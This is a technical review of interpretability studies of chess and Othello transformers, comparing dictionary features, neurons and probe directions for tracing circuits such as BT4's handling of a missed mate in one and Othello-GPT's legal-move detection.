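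Olah and colleagues think it may be possible to test every weight in a small model by removing it and measuring the loss. An Othello model would suit this test well, because a program can generate as many games as needed. With this test, the method would no longer be patch-free, but a researcher could use the relevance graph to choose a few edges to test first, such as the four inputs to the A1 union feature.

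## Feature circuits in chess transformers

BT4 is much larger than the Othello models, and it has to choose a good move, not just a legal one. Lin and colleagues use the transcoders and Lorsas they fitted to every MLP and attention layer to trace which features lead BT4 to a particular move. They call the result a reasoning pathway. They measure every edge by altering a feature and running BT4 again, so their method isn't patch-free.

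### Building a pathway by steering

Steering a feature means adding a multiple of its decoder vector to the residual stream and letting the rest of the network run as usual:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha f_i\, d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature's strength and $d_i$ its decoder vector. Lin and colleagues set $\alpha = -1$, which removes the feature's contribution. For a chosen position and move, they then:

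1. remove each active feature in turn and record how much the move's probability changes;
2. keep the features with the most influence (200 in their main example);
3. remove each of these features again and record the relative change, $(\tilde f_j - f_j)/f_j$, in every kept feature $j$ from a later layer;
4. discard edges that change the downstream feature by less than 10%, and group features with related meanings for display.

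They concentrate on moves with a probability above 25%, where noise matters less.

The steered runs use BT4's own layers, and the dictionaries only supply the directions and read off the results. Reconstruction errors therefore stay in the network and don't distort its behaviour. The runs also include any self-repair by later layers. Lin and colleagues count this as an advantage because self-repair is part of how the network responds, but it may also cause step 2 to drop an important feature.

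An edge in a pathway can link two features that aren't directly connected. Suppose feature A activates B, B activates C and C activates D, with no other connections. Removing A also turns off B, C and D, so steering produces an edge from A to each of them. It produces six edges in total, although only three connections exist.

### The patch-free edge that BT4's dictionaries would allow

The same transcoders and Lorsas could also give linear edges of the kind that Othello researchers used. BT4 rescales the residual stream after every layer, so a feature's contribution passes through several rescalings before a later feature reads it. If we fix these at their recorded values, they combine into one matrix $M_t$ for square $t$. A feature $k$ on that square then contributes

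$$f_{k,t}\,(e_j \cdot M_t d_k)$$

to the input of transcoder feature $j$ on the same square, where $e_j$ is $j$'s encoder vector. With attention weights frozen too, it contributes

$$A^h_{st}\, f_{k,t}\,(w^h_V \cdot M_t d_k)$$

to Lorsa feature $h$ on square $s$, where $A^h_{st}$ is the weight that $h$ gives to square $t$ and $w^h_V$ is the direction it reads. Both formulas count only direct connections, so in the example above they would give three edges.

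The BT4 paper doesn't report such edges in its main text or appendices. The closest quantity is what Lin and colleagues call a z-pattern, $A^h_{st}(w^h_V \cdot x_t)$, which measures how much each square contributes to a Lorsa feature. It is the sum of the second formula over all upstream features on square $t$, plus terms for the input encoding, biases and reconstruction errors. They know, for example, that a feature on h7 draws on d3, but they don't calculate which features on d3 contribute.

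A patch-free graph of BT4 would leave a lot unexplained. The replacement modules explain more than 60% of the variance in the outputs they approximate, but the Lorsas in the middle layers do noticeably worse than the other modules. The unexplained variance would appear in the graph as error nodes.

One of their results suggests that patch-free scores might still rank features well. They varied $\alpha$ between −2 and 2 for random features in 100 positions, and the top move's probability changed almost linearly, with an average absolute correlation of 0.96. A gradient from a single run might therefore predict the effect of removing one feature, but it wouldn't predict the effect of removing several, because features that compensate for each other don't have additive effects.

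### Is this the first full decomposition?

Lin and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first work to decompose both the MLP and attention modules of a transformer for interpretability. Taken literally, this claim is wrong, because He and colleagues had already decomposed both in the small Othello-GPT. Three of the Othello researchers also co-wrote the BT4 paper, which mentions the Othello work as an attempt at patch-free circuit discovery.

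The claim holds up better if it is narrowed to the use of a sparse replacement for every attention layer as well as every MLP, which is new. He et al. used autoencoders throughout, and the 6×6 Othello graph on LessWrong used them for attention, so neither replaced the attention layers' computation.

### Checking feature labels against the rules

Lin and colleagues tested the labels of 21 features by writing a rule for each, such as "a square that one of our bishops can reach", and comparing it with up to 1,000 activations of that feature. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of rule-satisfying squares where the feature is active.

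| Feature | Type and layer | What it marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12663 | transcoder, 0 | own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| 7083 | Lorsa, 0 | square that an opposing rook defends along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| 14502 | Lorsa, 7 | square that an own bishop can reach | 86.3% | 65.8% |
| 9586 | Lorsa, 8 | square that an own bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| 6695 | transcoder, 1 | square where the opposing queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
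| 7425 | transcoder, 13 | square where an own queen or rook could give mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| 120 | transcoder, 14 | square that the preferred move starts from | 88.0% | 1.7% |

Labels are very accurate for simple facts but much less accurate for tactics. For feature 7425, more than a third of the active squares don't fit the description. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall mainly to feature splitting, in which the dictionary divides a concept more finely than the human rule does. The rule for feature 120 compares the feature with BT4's own output rather than with the rules of chess.

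The test counts a feature as active only when its activation exceeds 10% of its maximum, so it doesn't cover weak activations. The 21 features also aren't a random sample of the roughly 490,000 in BT4's dictionaries, so the results show that some features have precise meanings, but not how common such features are.

Low recall makes it risky to interpret an inactive feature. Feature 7083 is inactive on about three quarters of the squares that satisfy its rule, so its inactivity on a square is weak evidence that no rook defends that square.

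### A mate in one that BT4 misses

The main example is a position in which White can give checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. These are the pieces that matter, with capitals for White and small letters for Black. Letters mark columns here, unlike in the Othello diagrams:

```
     d  e  f  g  h
 8   -  -  -  -  k
 7   -  -  r  n  p
 6   -  -  P  .  .
 5   -  -  .  -  .
 4   -  .  -  -  .
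 3   B  -  -  -  Q
 2   -  -  -  P  -
```

The bishop on d3 protects h7, so the king can't take the queen there, and Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from taking it. Yet BT4 gives Qxh7+ only a 28.8% probability, behind the pawn capture fxg7+ at 35.8% and just ahead of Qxd7 at 26.1%. BT4 rarely misses a mate in one, so the position is more useful for studying a failure than for showing how BT4 usually handles such puzzles, although Lin and colleagues call the case representative.

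They changed the network's activations in several ways and recorded the probability of Qxh7+:

| Change | Qxh7+ |
|---|---|
| None | 28.75% |
| Mask attention from h7 to d3 in three bishop features | 23.35% |
| Steer the same three features with $\alpha = -2$ | 0.7% |
| Copy the rook-coverage feature from g7 to h7 | 9.32% |
| Remove the own-pawn feature on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% |

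Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, bring information about the bishop from d3 to h7. This information is essential because without the bishop, Black's king could take the queen. A complete circuit for the bishop's support should therefore account for nearly all of the move's probability. Masking the three attention entries removes less than a fifth of that probability, so most of the support must reach the output in some other way.

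Lin and colleagues explain this by cross-layer superposition, in which features in several layers do the same job and can replace each other. The three features write in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random features. Steering them with $\alpha = -2$ almost eliminates the move. But this setting subtracts each feature twice, which leaves a negative amount rather than zero. The drop to 0.7% could mean that the extra subtraction cancelled the backup features, or that it put the network into a state that no real position produces. Subtracting random vectors of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

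The rook-coverage feature, number 7083, is active on g7 but not on h7, which is correct because the rook defends the knight on g7 and the knight blocks its path to h7. Copying the activation to h7 simulates a board on which the rook defends the pawn there, and the probability of Qxh7+ falls by two thirds. Four later features on h7 turn off completely, including one that represents the knight blocking the rook, and a feature for mating squares falls by 31.5%. All these changes are in the direction expected if the rook defended h7.

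The experiment shows that BT4 would respond to a rook-coverage signal on h7, but not that it relies on the signal's absence to recognise the mate. The feature may also be narrower than its label, because its verification rule involves an opposing knight and it is active on a knight in this position. If the feature represents only knights that a rook defends, it would be inactive on the h7 pawn even if the rook did defend that pawn.

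Removing the feature for the g2 pawn has almost the same effect as removing the pawn itself, which is good evidence that the feature carries the pawn's presence to the rest of the network. Lin and colleagues go further and conclude that BT4 overrates its defences when the pawn is there, which makes it less sensitive to an immediate win. Their explanation is that the pawn protects the queen on h3, so the network is more likely to move the queen when the pawn is gone.

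The pawn protects h3, but there may be a simpler explanation. If White plays fxg7+ without a pawn on g2, Black's rook can recapture, apparently with check along the open column, and White's queen has no defender. BT4 may be correctly rating fxg7+ as a worse move on the altered board. This would explain its choice there, but not why it did not clearly prefer one move on the original board.

Removing the pawn feature raised the logit of Qxh7+ from 2.04 to 3.53 and lowered those of fxg7+ and Qxd7 by 3.05 and 4.19. The probability of Qxh7+ would have reached about 72% if only the rival moves' logits had changed, and about 64% if only its own had. Part of the improvement therefore comes from BT4 assigning lower logits to the alternatives.

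The intermediate features account for little of the pawn feature's effect. Removing the pawn feature weakens a feature for queen exchanges by 37%, but steering the exchange feature with $\alpha = -2$ raises the probability of Qxh7+ by only 3.62 percentage points, compared with 61.8 for the pawn feature. The same steering raises Qxd7 by 2.03 points, whereas removing the pawn feature cuts it from 26.1% to 0.28%. Another proposed step is a feature for rook threats, which moves from g2 to g7 when the pawn feature is removed. Copying it to g7 lowers fxg7+ by 3.2 points, out of a total fall of 34.6. These effects have the right sign for the mate, but they leave most of the mechanism unexplained.

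### Do different moves use different features?

To look beyond single cases, Lin and colleagues compared the pathways for BT4's two most likely moves across many positions. They kept the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number in both lists by the number in either:

| Positions | Overlap | Shared features, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
| Confident (top two moves more than 80 points apart) | 1.63% | about 3 |
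| Confused (less than 20 points apart) | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |
| Random features, for comparison | 0.17% | less than 1 |

They interpret the low overlap as parallel reasoning, in which BT4 evaluates different moves with largely separate features. This is plausible, but the measure depends on probabilities, which must sum to one across moves. If only two moves have a real chance and removing a feature lowers one's probability by 10 points, the other's must rise by 10 points. The two moves' feature lists will then be identical if features are ranked by the size of their effect in either direction, but will have no features in common if only those that support the move are kept. The description of the algorithm doesn't specify which ranking is used, although the low overlap is easier to explain if only supporting features count. Measuring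 effects on logits would avoid the problem.

Path cohesion and path coupling measure how strongly the features affect each other. Cohesion is the average relative change in a later feature when the researchers remove an earlier feature in the same move's pathway. Coupling is the same average when the two features are in different moves' pathways. In confident positions, cohesion is 67.1% and coupling is 1.8%.

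This contrast is large, and competition between moves can't directly produce it because both measures concern feature activations. But the 67.1% figure doesn't mean that the features in a pathway are densely connected, because steering also captures indirect effects, so a simple chain would have high cohesion. Relative changes can also be very large for weak features. A feature that rises from 0.1 to 1 has changed by 900%, and a few such cases could raise the average considerably.

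The influential features also converge on the move's source and target squares. In 1,000 random positions, these squares' share of the features' total effect rose with depth and was close to 1 by layer 14. Some convergence is inevitable because BT4's output stage calculates a move's logit from those two squares alone. The result is a useful check on the method, and the gradual rise shows that the information arrives over multiple layers.

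Researchers can use the rules of chess to confirm what a bishop or rook feature represents and whether an intervention changes a mating move in the expected direction. The rules don't determine how many features two moves should share, so researchers can't use them to check any of these averages.

### Look-ahead

To find a checkmate that takes more than one move, a player has to consider positions that aren't on the board yet. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this ability in T82, an older LC0 network. They used 22,500 puzzles that T82 solves but a weaker network doesn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4.

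They found that the square where White's second move lands, h4 in this puzzle, has an unusually strong effect on the choice of the first move. Replacing the activations there in layer 10 with those from a slightly altered board lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. The most influential unrelated square had an average effect of 0.55. In later layers, the information moves to the square where the first move lands, here g6.

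One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, helps carry this information. Setting just one of its attention weights to zero (in this example, the weight with which g6 attends to h4) lowers the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also identified 78 heads that follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the second move's landing square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. They also trained a probe that predicts with 92% accuracy where White's second move will land.

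Lin and colleagues traced what appears to be the same puzzle in BT4. The pathway for the knight sacrifice contains features for the pawn's control of g6 and a cluster of rook-attack features on h4. A Lorsa feature in layer 14 then moves information about the rook back to g6. L12H12 moves information in the same direction, but the two can't be the same component because they belong to different networks.

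L12H12 moves something important from h4 to g6, and the BT4 features in the pathway suggest that it is the rook's attack. But the pathway describes only one puzzle, while Jenner and colleagues tested thousands. Masking the attention from g6 to h4 in the layer 14 feature would be the natural equivalent of their experiment, but Lin and colleagues don't report doing this.

They describe a similar route for defence in another position, where Black's queen and rook threaten mate on h7 and BT4 defends with a knight. A layer 13 feature on h7 marks that the knight can defend that square, and a layer 14 feature passes this information to the square where the knight should move.

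Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extends their work and reports evidence that the network considers alternative lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Separate pathways for rival moves in BT4 would fit the evidence about alternative lines, but they don't show how the network compares those lines.

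### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

A network can also look ahead successfully and then play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move T82 would choose if each layer were its last. In some puzzles, a middle layer ranks the winning move first but the final output doesn't. They collected 8,648 of these forgotten puzzles, 45.6% of which end in checkmate. Look-ahead still seems to work in them, since cutting the same weight in L12H12 also lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases.

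They argue that the late layers bias the network towards safe moves. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one. To test this, they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. But it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering may make the network better at sacrifices in general rather than only undoing an override by the late layers.

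This result resembles the claim that BT4 gives too much weight to defence in the mate-in-one position, but it is based on far more puzzles. The two cases may still have different causes. Lin and colleagues don't report whether any earlier layer of BT4 ranked Qxh7+ first.

The forgotten puzzles show why an accurate circuit for the winning move may fail to predict what the network plays. In 63.4% of them, the winning move still ranks first after the last attention layer, so the final MLP must displace it. A circuit that explained the network's choice would have to include the features in that MLP that lower the winning move's score or raise its rival's, and a circuit built only from features that support the winning move would omit them.

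### Chess dictionaries without circuits

Researchers have also trained dictionaries on networks that predict human moves, without tracing circuits through them. Monroe and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder on two neighbouring MLP layers of Maia-3. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and any later layer in the set, so one feature can represent something that would otherwise need a copy in each layer.

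The dictionary has 8,192 features. Monroe and colleagues annotated samples from both layers and marked six features as uninterpretable and one as only partly interpretable. The others include a square from which a knight could give check and an enemy piece pinned to a rook. They present these labels as descriptions of strongly activating squares and don't report precision or recall. Studying two of the eight layers also isn't enough to trace a feature back to the input or forward to a move.

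Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (*Playing Dumb*, 2026) studied Maia-2, which imitates chess players of a chosen skill level. They trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on the MLP output of each of its two transformer blocks, then steered the model by strengthening the features most associated with a relevant chess concept. They tested this on positions where Maia-2 blunders when imitating a weak player but finds the best move when imitating a strong one. At the lowest skill levels, steering with these features raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while steering with random features gave 16.3%.

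These features clearly influence the choice of move, but the experiment doesn't show what activates them or which later computations they affect. The dictionaries would be awkward to use for tracing attention, because Jiao and colleagues trained them on activations averaged over all eight tokens. Maia-2's tokens represent learned feature maps of the whole board, so even without averaging, an edge between tokens wouldn't correspond to an edge between squares.

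Karvonen and colleagues' dictionaries for the chess language model cover a single layer, so they can show that the model represents the board but not how it constructs that representation. According to Monroe and colleagues, emerging evidence suggests that models trained on move sequences reconstruct the board at every token. A circuit for this reconstruction would be easier to check than a circuit for choosing a move, because the rules determine the contents of every square.

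## Dictionary features compared with neurons and probe directions

Using dictionary features requires training a dictionary for every layer and labeling thousands of features, whereas neurons are already part of the model and linear probes are quick to train. The extra work is worthwhile only if the resulting circuits are better. To use a unit in a circuit, we need to know when it is active and how it affects later layers, but much of the evidence on all three kinds of unit covers only when they are active.

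### Circuits built from probe directions

Nanda discovered the "mine, theirs or empty" representation by looking at neuron 1393 in layer 5 of the original Othello-GPT (L5N1393). The neuron seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. (Rows have letters here, and columns run from 0 to 7.) In both cases, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine from the point of view of the player to move.

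This also explained why Li and colleagues' linear probes for black and white had failed. Those probes had an error rate of 20.4%, compared with 1.7% for probes with a hidden layer. The table shows the problem for one square:

| Player to move | Disc on D1 | Value along "mine minus theirs" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | black | positive |
| Black | white | negative |
| White | black | negative |
| White | white | positive |

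A black disc can have either sign along this direction, so a linear probe can't read the disc's colour from it, even if the probe also has access to whose turn it is. Nanda suspects that the probes with a hidden layer worked by combining the sign with whose turn it is.

Probe directions can also show what a neuron responds to. A neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input weights, so the dot product of those weights with a probe direction measures how strongly the property drives the neuron. Nanda used two directions per square: mine minus theirs, and empty minus the average of the other two. For L5N1393, they picked out this line pattern, with T for theirs, M for mine and a dot for empty:

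```
     0  1  2
 C   .  -  -
 D   -  T  -
 E   -  -  M
```

The pattern makes C0 a legal move. Another researcher used the same method on neuron L5N415 and found that it responds when F2 is empty, F3 holds an opponent's piece and F4 holds the current player's piece, and that its output weights mark F2 as legal. Together, the probe directions and the weights trace a small circuit from the board to a legal move without a dictionary.

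However, Nanda later calculated that probe directions accounted for only 64% of L5N1393's input weights. The other weights may be interference, or they may respond to something nobody has trained a probe to find.

Probes may miss very little about the properties they target. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each square after layer 5, erased the directions it found, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three states. The residual stream there therefore seems to hold only one linear copy of the board, so a circuit needs just two directions per square at that layer. By contrast, He and colleagues' dictionaries contain many near-duplicate features.

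Probe directions also work well for changing the model's behaviour. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, reports near-perfect results from using them to edit the model's internal board. After these edits, the model chose only moves that were legal on the edited board.

A probe detects only the property it is trained to predict, so a poor choice of target can mislead researchers. Li and colleagues made the reasonable choice of the colours that a person sees on the board, and their linear probes missed a linear representation of the board. A successful probe also doesn't show where the model first computes a property. Nanda trained his probe on layer 6 and learned only afterwards that the model had finished computing the board by layer 4.

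### The bag of heuristics

In 2024, four researchers in a training programme under Nanda tried to reverse-engineer the original Othello-GPT, mainly by studying its neurons. One of their circuits explains L1N421, a neuron in the second MLP layer that follows this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are theirs. ("Theirs" means the player who has just moved, because these researchers define ownership from the point of view of the next player. He and colleagues' labels do the opposite.)

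The rule is a guess that A4 and D4 now enclose the two discs between them. It can be wrong because the neuron's activation doesn't depend on who owns B4 or C4. When it is wrong, later layers usually correct the model's representation of the board, but the model needs more layers to reach the right one.

L0N377, a neuron in the first layer, inhibits L1N421 unless B4 is in the move list. When B4 is in the list, three attention heads suppress L0N377, so L1N421 can respond. A patch-free trace would probably miss this dependence on B4, since ADC assigns almost no credit to silencing a neuron.

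The dictionary circuit that He et al. describe for a flipped disc, L1M379, is at the same depth and takes a similar shortcut, using who played on each square rather than who owns the disc now. The two circuits come from different models, but they give much the same picture of how a model detects flips in its early layers.

The team's best guess was that Othello-GPT computes the board with many independent rules of this kind, which they called a bag of heuristics. They couldn't rule out that it also uses a more compact algorithm.

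Neurons turned out to be very good at recognising legal moves. There are 1,036 line patterns on the board, 15 to 18 for each square. The team found 610 neurons that detect whether any of a group of patterns for one move is present, each with an F1 score above 0.99 on 60,000 boards. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A score above 0.99 requires both to be above 0.98. In layers 4 to 6, neurons this accurate cover 75.2% of the patterns, although a neuron usually responds to several patterns and doesn't distinguish between them.

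Removing one of these neurons from layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, so no single neuron is essential. In the last layer, removing one raised the probability by an average of 15%, which means those neurons suppress legal moves. The dictionary feature m2f683 in the 6×6 relevance graph also suppresses legal moves, so this behaviour can be found with or without a dictionary. In both cases the researchers suspected that the suppression helps the model spread probability evenly over the legal moves.

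### Decision trees for single neurons

Singh and colleagues, including two members of the 2024 team, automated the search for rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the activation from the state of each square, the last move and the discs that had just flipped. Each tree was a branching series of yes-or-no questions, with at most four on any path. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%).

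Each tree converts into a rule of the form "(A and B and C) or (D and E and F)", the same form as the rule for legal moves. But the trees are limited to four questions, and a line pattern with three opposing discs involves five squares, so they can't express it exactly.

To test the rules, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons in several layers with their trees' predictions. The model still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons instead sharply reduced accuracy, especially for layers 5 and 6. This is good evidence for the rules, but the other neurons were still in place, so the test doesn't show that the model could work with rules alone.

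They also tested individual line patterns. For each square, they chose two patterns that make it legal and removed the neurons whose rules matched one of them. They then compared boards that had only this target pattern with boards that had only the other. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, where the method worked best:

| Effect on the legal move | Target pattern | Other pattern |
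|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability (percentage points) | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Share of cases where probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Share of cases where it fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |

Singh and colleagues describe the effect as about 5 to 10 times stronger for the target pattern. This roughly describes the large drops, but the average fall was only 2.7 times as large for the logit and twice as large for the probability. Even on boards with the target pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases. The neurons they removed are clearly involved but, as the researchers acknowledge, are not the whole circuit.

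A circuit description needs a neuron's output weights as well as a rule for when the neuron is active, because even an accurate rule does not show what the neuron does. Of the four neurons whose activity best indicates that G2 has just flipped, two write "G2 is theirs" to the residual stream, and the other two have different functions.

### Zhang's dictionaries for 6×6 Othello

Zhang similarly used decision trees to test dictionary features. The six-layer model has a width of 128 and learned from about 5.7 million random games. Its accuracy is 99.62%, which Zhang measured by taking as many of its top predictions as there are legal moves and counting how many are legal.

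Zhang trained a transcoder for each MLP and a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream after each layer, with 8,192 features in each dictionary. Each feature uses the JumpReLU function, which outputs the feature's input $z_i$ if it is above a learned threshold $\theta_i$ and zero otherwise.

The training objective was unusual. Most transcoders learn to reproduce the MLP's output, but Zhang's learned to keep the whole model's predictions accurate while using few features:

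$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\, \lVert h \rVert_0$$

Here $\lVert h \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. Every dictionary kept accuracy within 0.33 percentage points of the original. Zhang concludes that any features that remain hard to explain must reflect the model's own representations and not poor training. This conclusion is too strong because the objective did not require a transcoder to match the MLP's output, so a transcoder could lead to good predictions while computing something different from the MLP.

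Zhang then trained decision trees to predict when each feature was active, using about 700 yes-or-no facts about the board and the move history and allowing up to ten questions in a row. The percentages in this table are the shares of features whose tree exceeded the given F1 score:

| Layer | Active transcoder features per move | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | SAE, above 0.99 | SAE, above 0.90 |
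|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 10.3 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 19.2 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 29.9 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 227.9 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

The share of features with near-perfect rules falls steadily with depth. At the lower cutoff, the transcoders get worse until layer 3 and then improve, while the autoencoders do best in the middle layers. A feature with a moderate score isn't necessarily readable, since Zhang notes that most of the moderate scores in the last layer come from deep, complicated trees.

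The poor result for the last layer may be due more to the method than to the model. The last transcoder has 228 active features for a 128-dimensional vector, so it is hardly sparse, and it is much denser than even He and colleagues' dictionaries. Zhang found that changing $\lambda$ made almost no difference, so there is no sparser version to compare it with.

The choice of questions probably matters too. Zhang's questions cover how many moves are legal and roughly where they are, but don't seem to include whether a particular square is legal. A feature that means "A1 is legal" could therefore get a low score despite its simple meaning. On a 6×6 board, A1 has 12 line patterns, since the line can run in three directions and contain one to four opposing discs, and a tree would have to rebuild all of them from single squares. Zhang also considers the questions the main bottleneck. A more powerful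 classifier of 100 trees helped with relatively few features, and 13% of transcoder features and 20% of autoencoder features stayed below 0.90 with either classifier.

### How many of those features the model needs

Zhang also removed the least active features from each transcoder for as long as accuracy stayed at about 99.5%. The remaining sets were small compared with the dictionaries:

| Layer | Features needed | Of these, F1 above 0.99 |
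|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | 150 |
| 1 | 205 | 38 |
| 2 | 743 | 67 |
| 3 | 301 | 23 |
| 4 | 265 | 10 |
| 5 | 800 | 2 |

The last transcoder has 53 features with near-perfect rules, but only two of them are among the 800 that the model needs. This is a more serious problem for circuit tracing than the low percentage, because it suggests that the readable features contribute little to the model's predictions. However, removing features by how often they are active is an imperfect test of importance, since a rarely active feature may be essential on a few boards.

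Zhang is probably right that unlabelled features rule out complete circuit tracing for now, if the goal is to explain the whole network. A circuit for a single move needs labels only for its own features, and those in the A1 circuit of the 6×6 relevance graph are readable up to the last layer. But that circuit kept only a few of the inputs to each feature, and the omitted inputs may be harder to read.

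To find out whether the features affect the model's choices, Zhang ran six interventions on one 32-move game. Squares have numbers from 0 to 35:

| Intervention | Dictionary and layer | Quantity measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "the move is 32" with "the move is 18" | transcoder, 0 | moves legal only after 18 | 0.05% | 14.1% |
| Remove nine features for an opposing disc on 8 | transcoder, 4 | moves legal only without that disc | 0.02% | 7.37% |
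| Remove "19 is still unplayed" at one step | transcoder, 0 | move 19 | 40.5% | 21.4% |
| Remove a feature with a complicated rule | transcoder, 1 | all legal moves | 75.1% | 91.4% |
| Remove "16 is still unplayed" | SAE, 2 | move 16 | varies by step | down by over 90% at all 14 steps |
| Remove ten features for an opposing disc on 20 | SAE, 4 | moves legal only without that disc | 20.0% | 34.1% |

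Swapping the two move features cut the probability of moves that are legal only after 32 from 12.7% to 0.2%, so the model behaved as if the other move had been played.

The board edits were less successful. When Zhang removed the features for an opposing disc on square 8, the total probability of moves that depend on that disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. Baldwin's near-perfect edits suggest that probe directions are a better way to change who owns a square. The comparison isn't exact, because removing evidence for an opposing disc leaves it unclear whether the square should be empty or the player's own.

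The fourth intervention reduced the probability of an illegal move from 19.6% to 6.2%, so the feature was harmful on this board. We don't know whether the original MLP makes the same mistake or the transcoder introduced it.

Some of Zhang's features, such as "19 is still unplayed", may affect later units by becoming inactive, as neuron L0N377 does. Replacing neurons with sparse features therefore doesn't make conditions signaled this way easier to trace.

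### Does sparsity remove a ceiling on neurons?

Zhang claims that superposition limited Singh and colleagues' trees to an R² of about 0.8, and that sparse features remove this ceiling because trees for those features reach an F1 above 0.99. Singh and colleagues don't report such a ceiling. They attribute their trees' imperfect fit to limited depth and to computations that involve several neurons.

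The two scores also differ in that R² depends on how well a tree predicts the strength of an activation, whereas F1 depends only on how well it predicts whether the unit is on or off. Suppose a feature is off on half of all boards, has a strength of 1 on a quarter, and has a strength of 9 on the remaining quarter. A tree that predicts 0 whenever the feature is off and the average strength of 5 whenever it is on gets a perfect F1 of 1 but an R² of only 0.44.

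Zhang's scores also benefit from training and testing the trees on roughly equal numbers of active and inactive examples. In the first layer, the average live transcoder feature is active on only about 2.5% of moves. Suppose a tree catches 99% of the active cases and wrongly flags 1% of the inactive ones:

| Share of examples where the feature is active | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
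| 50% | 99% | 99% | 0.99 |
| 2.5% | 72% | 99% | 0.83 |

The rule would look almost perfect in the balanced test, yet more than a quarter of the moves it flagged in real games would be false positives. Zhang's trees also had more than twice as many possible inputs as Singh and colleagues' trees and could be up to ten splits deep instead of four. The models and board sizes also differed.

The 2024 team's results are direct evidence against a general ceiling on F1, since 610 raw neurons scored above 0.99. Those neurons are less than 4% of the model's 16,384, so sparse features could still be easier to describe on average. Sparse features also have one clear advantage in this kind of test, because their learned thresholds define when they are on. Singh and colleagues had to choose a cutoff for neurons and used 10% of each neuron's maximum.

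### Dictionaries and single squares

In 2024, a researcher reported that a sparse autoencoder trained on an Othello-GPT found only 9 of 180 board-state features, a total that matches three possible states for each of the 60 squares players can choose. The researcher later described the result as a single demonstration of what could go wrong. Readers questioned the quality of the model and suggested that the autoencoder might have learned combinations of squares instead.

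The usual L1 penalty favours features that combine facts. Suppose "A is mine" and "B is mine" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are true. Two separate features with a strength of 1 each give a total penalty of 2. One feature for the pair, pointing halfway between the two directions, gives the same vector with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. If two facts often occur together, the autoencoder can therefore lower the penalty by merging them, even if the model represents them separately.

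Karvonen and colleagues found signs of this in much better dictionaries. They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and compared the best results with linear probes. Coverage measures how well the single best feature predicts each disc or piece. Board reconstruction allows many features to contribute. It marks a piece as present if any active feature indicates that piece with a precision of at least 95%. A perfect score on either is 1:

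| Units | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Probes should score higher than dictionary features here because they learn from labels for exactly these properties. The gap between the two dictionary scores is more informative, because it shows that the features together reveal most of the Othello board even though many squares don't have a good feature of their own. If a move depends on D5, a trace may lead to several features for arrangements of discs that include D5, and a researcher would have to add up their contributions. With a probe direction, D5 would be a single node. Features for combinations of discs could still be useful later in the network, where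 the model has to recognise line patterns anyway.

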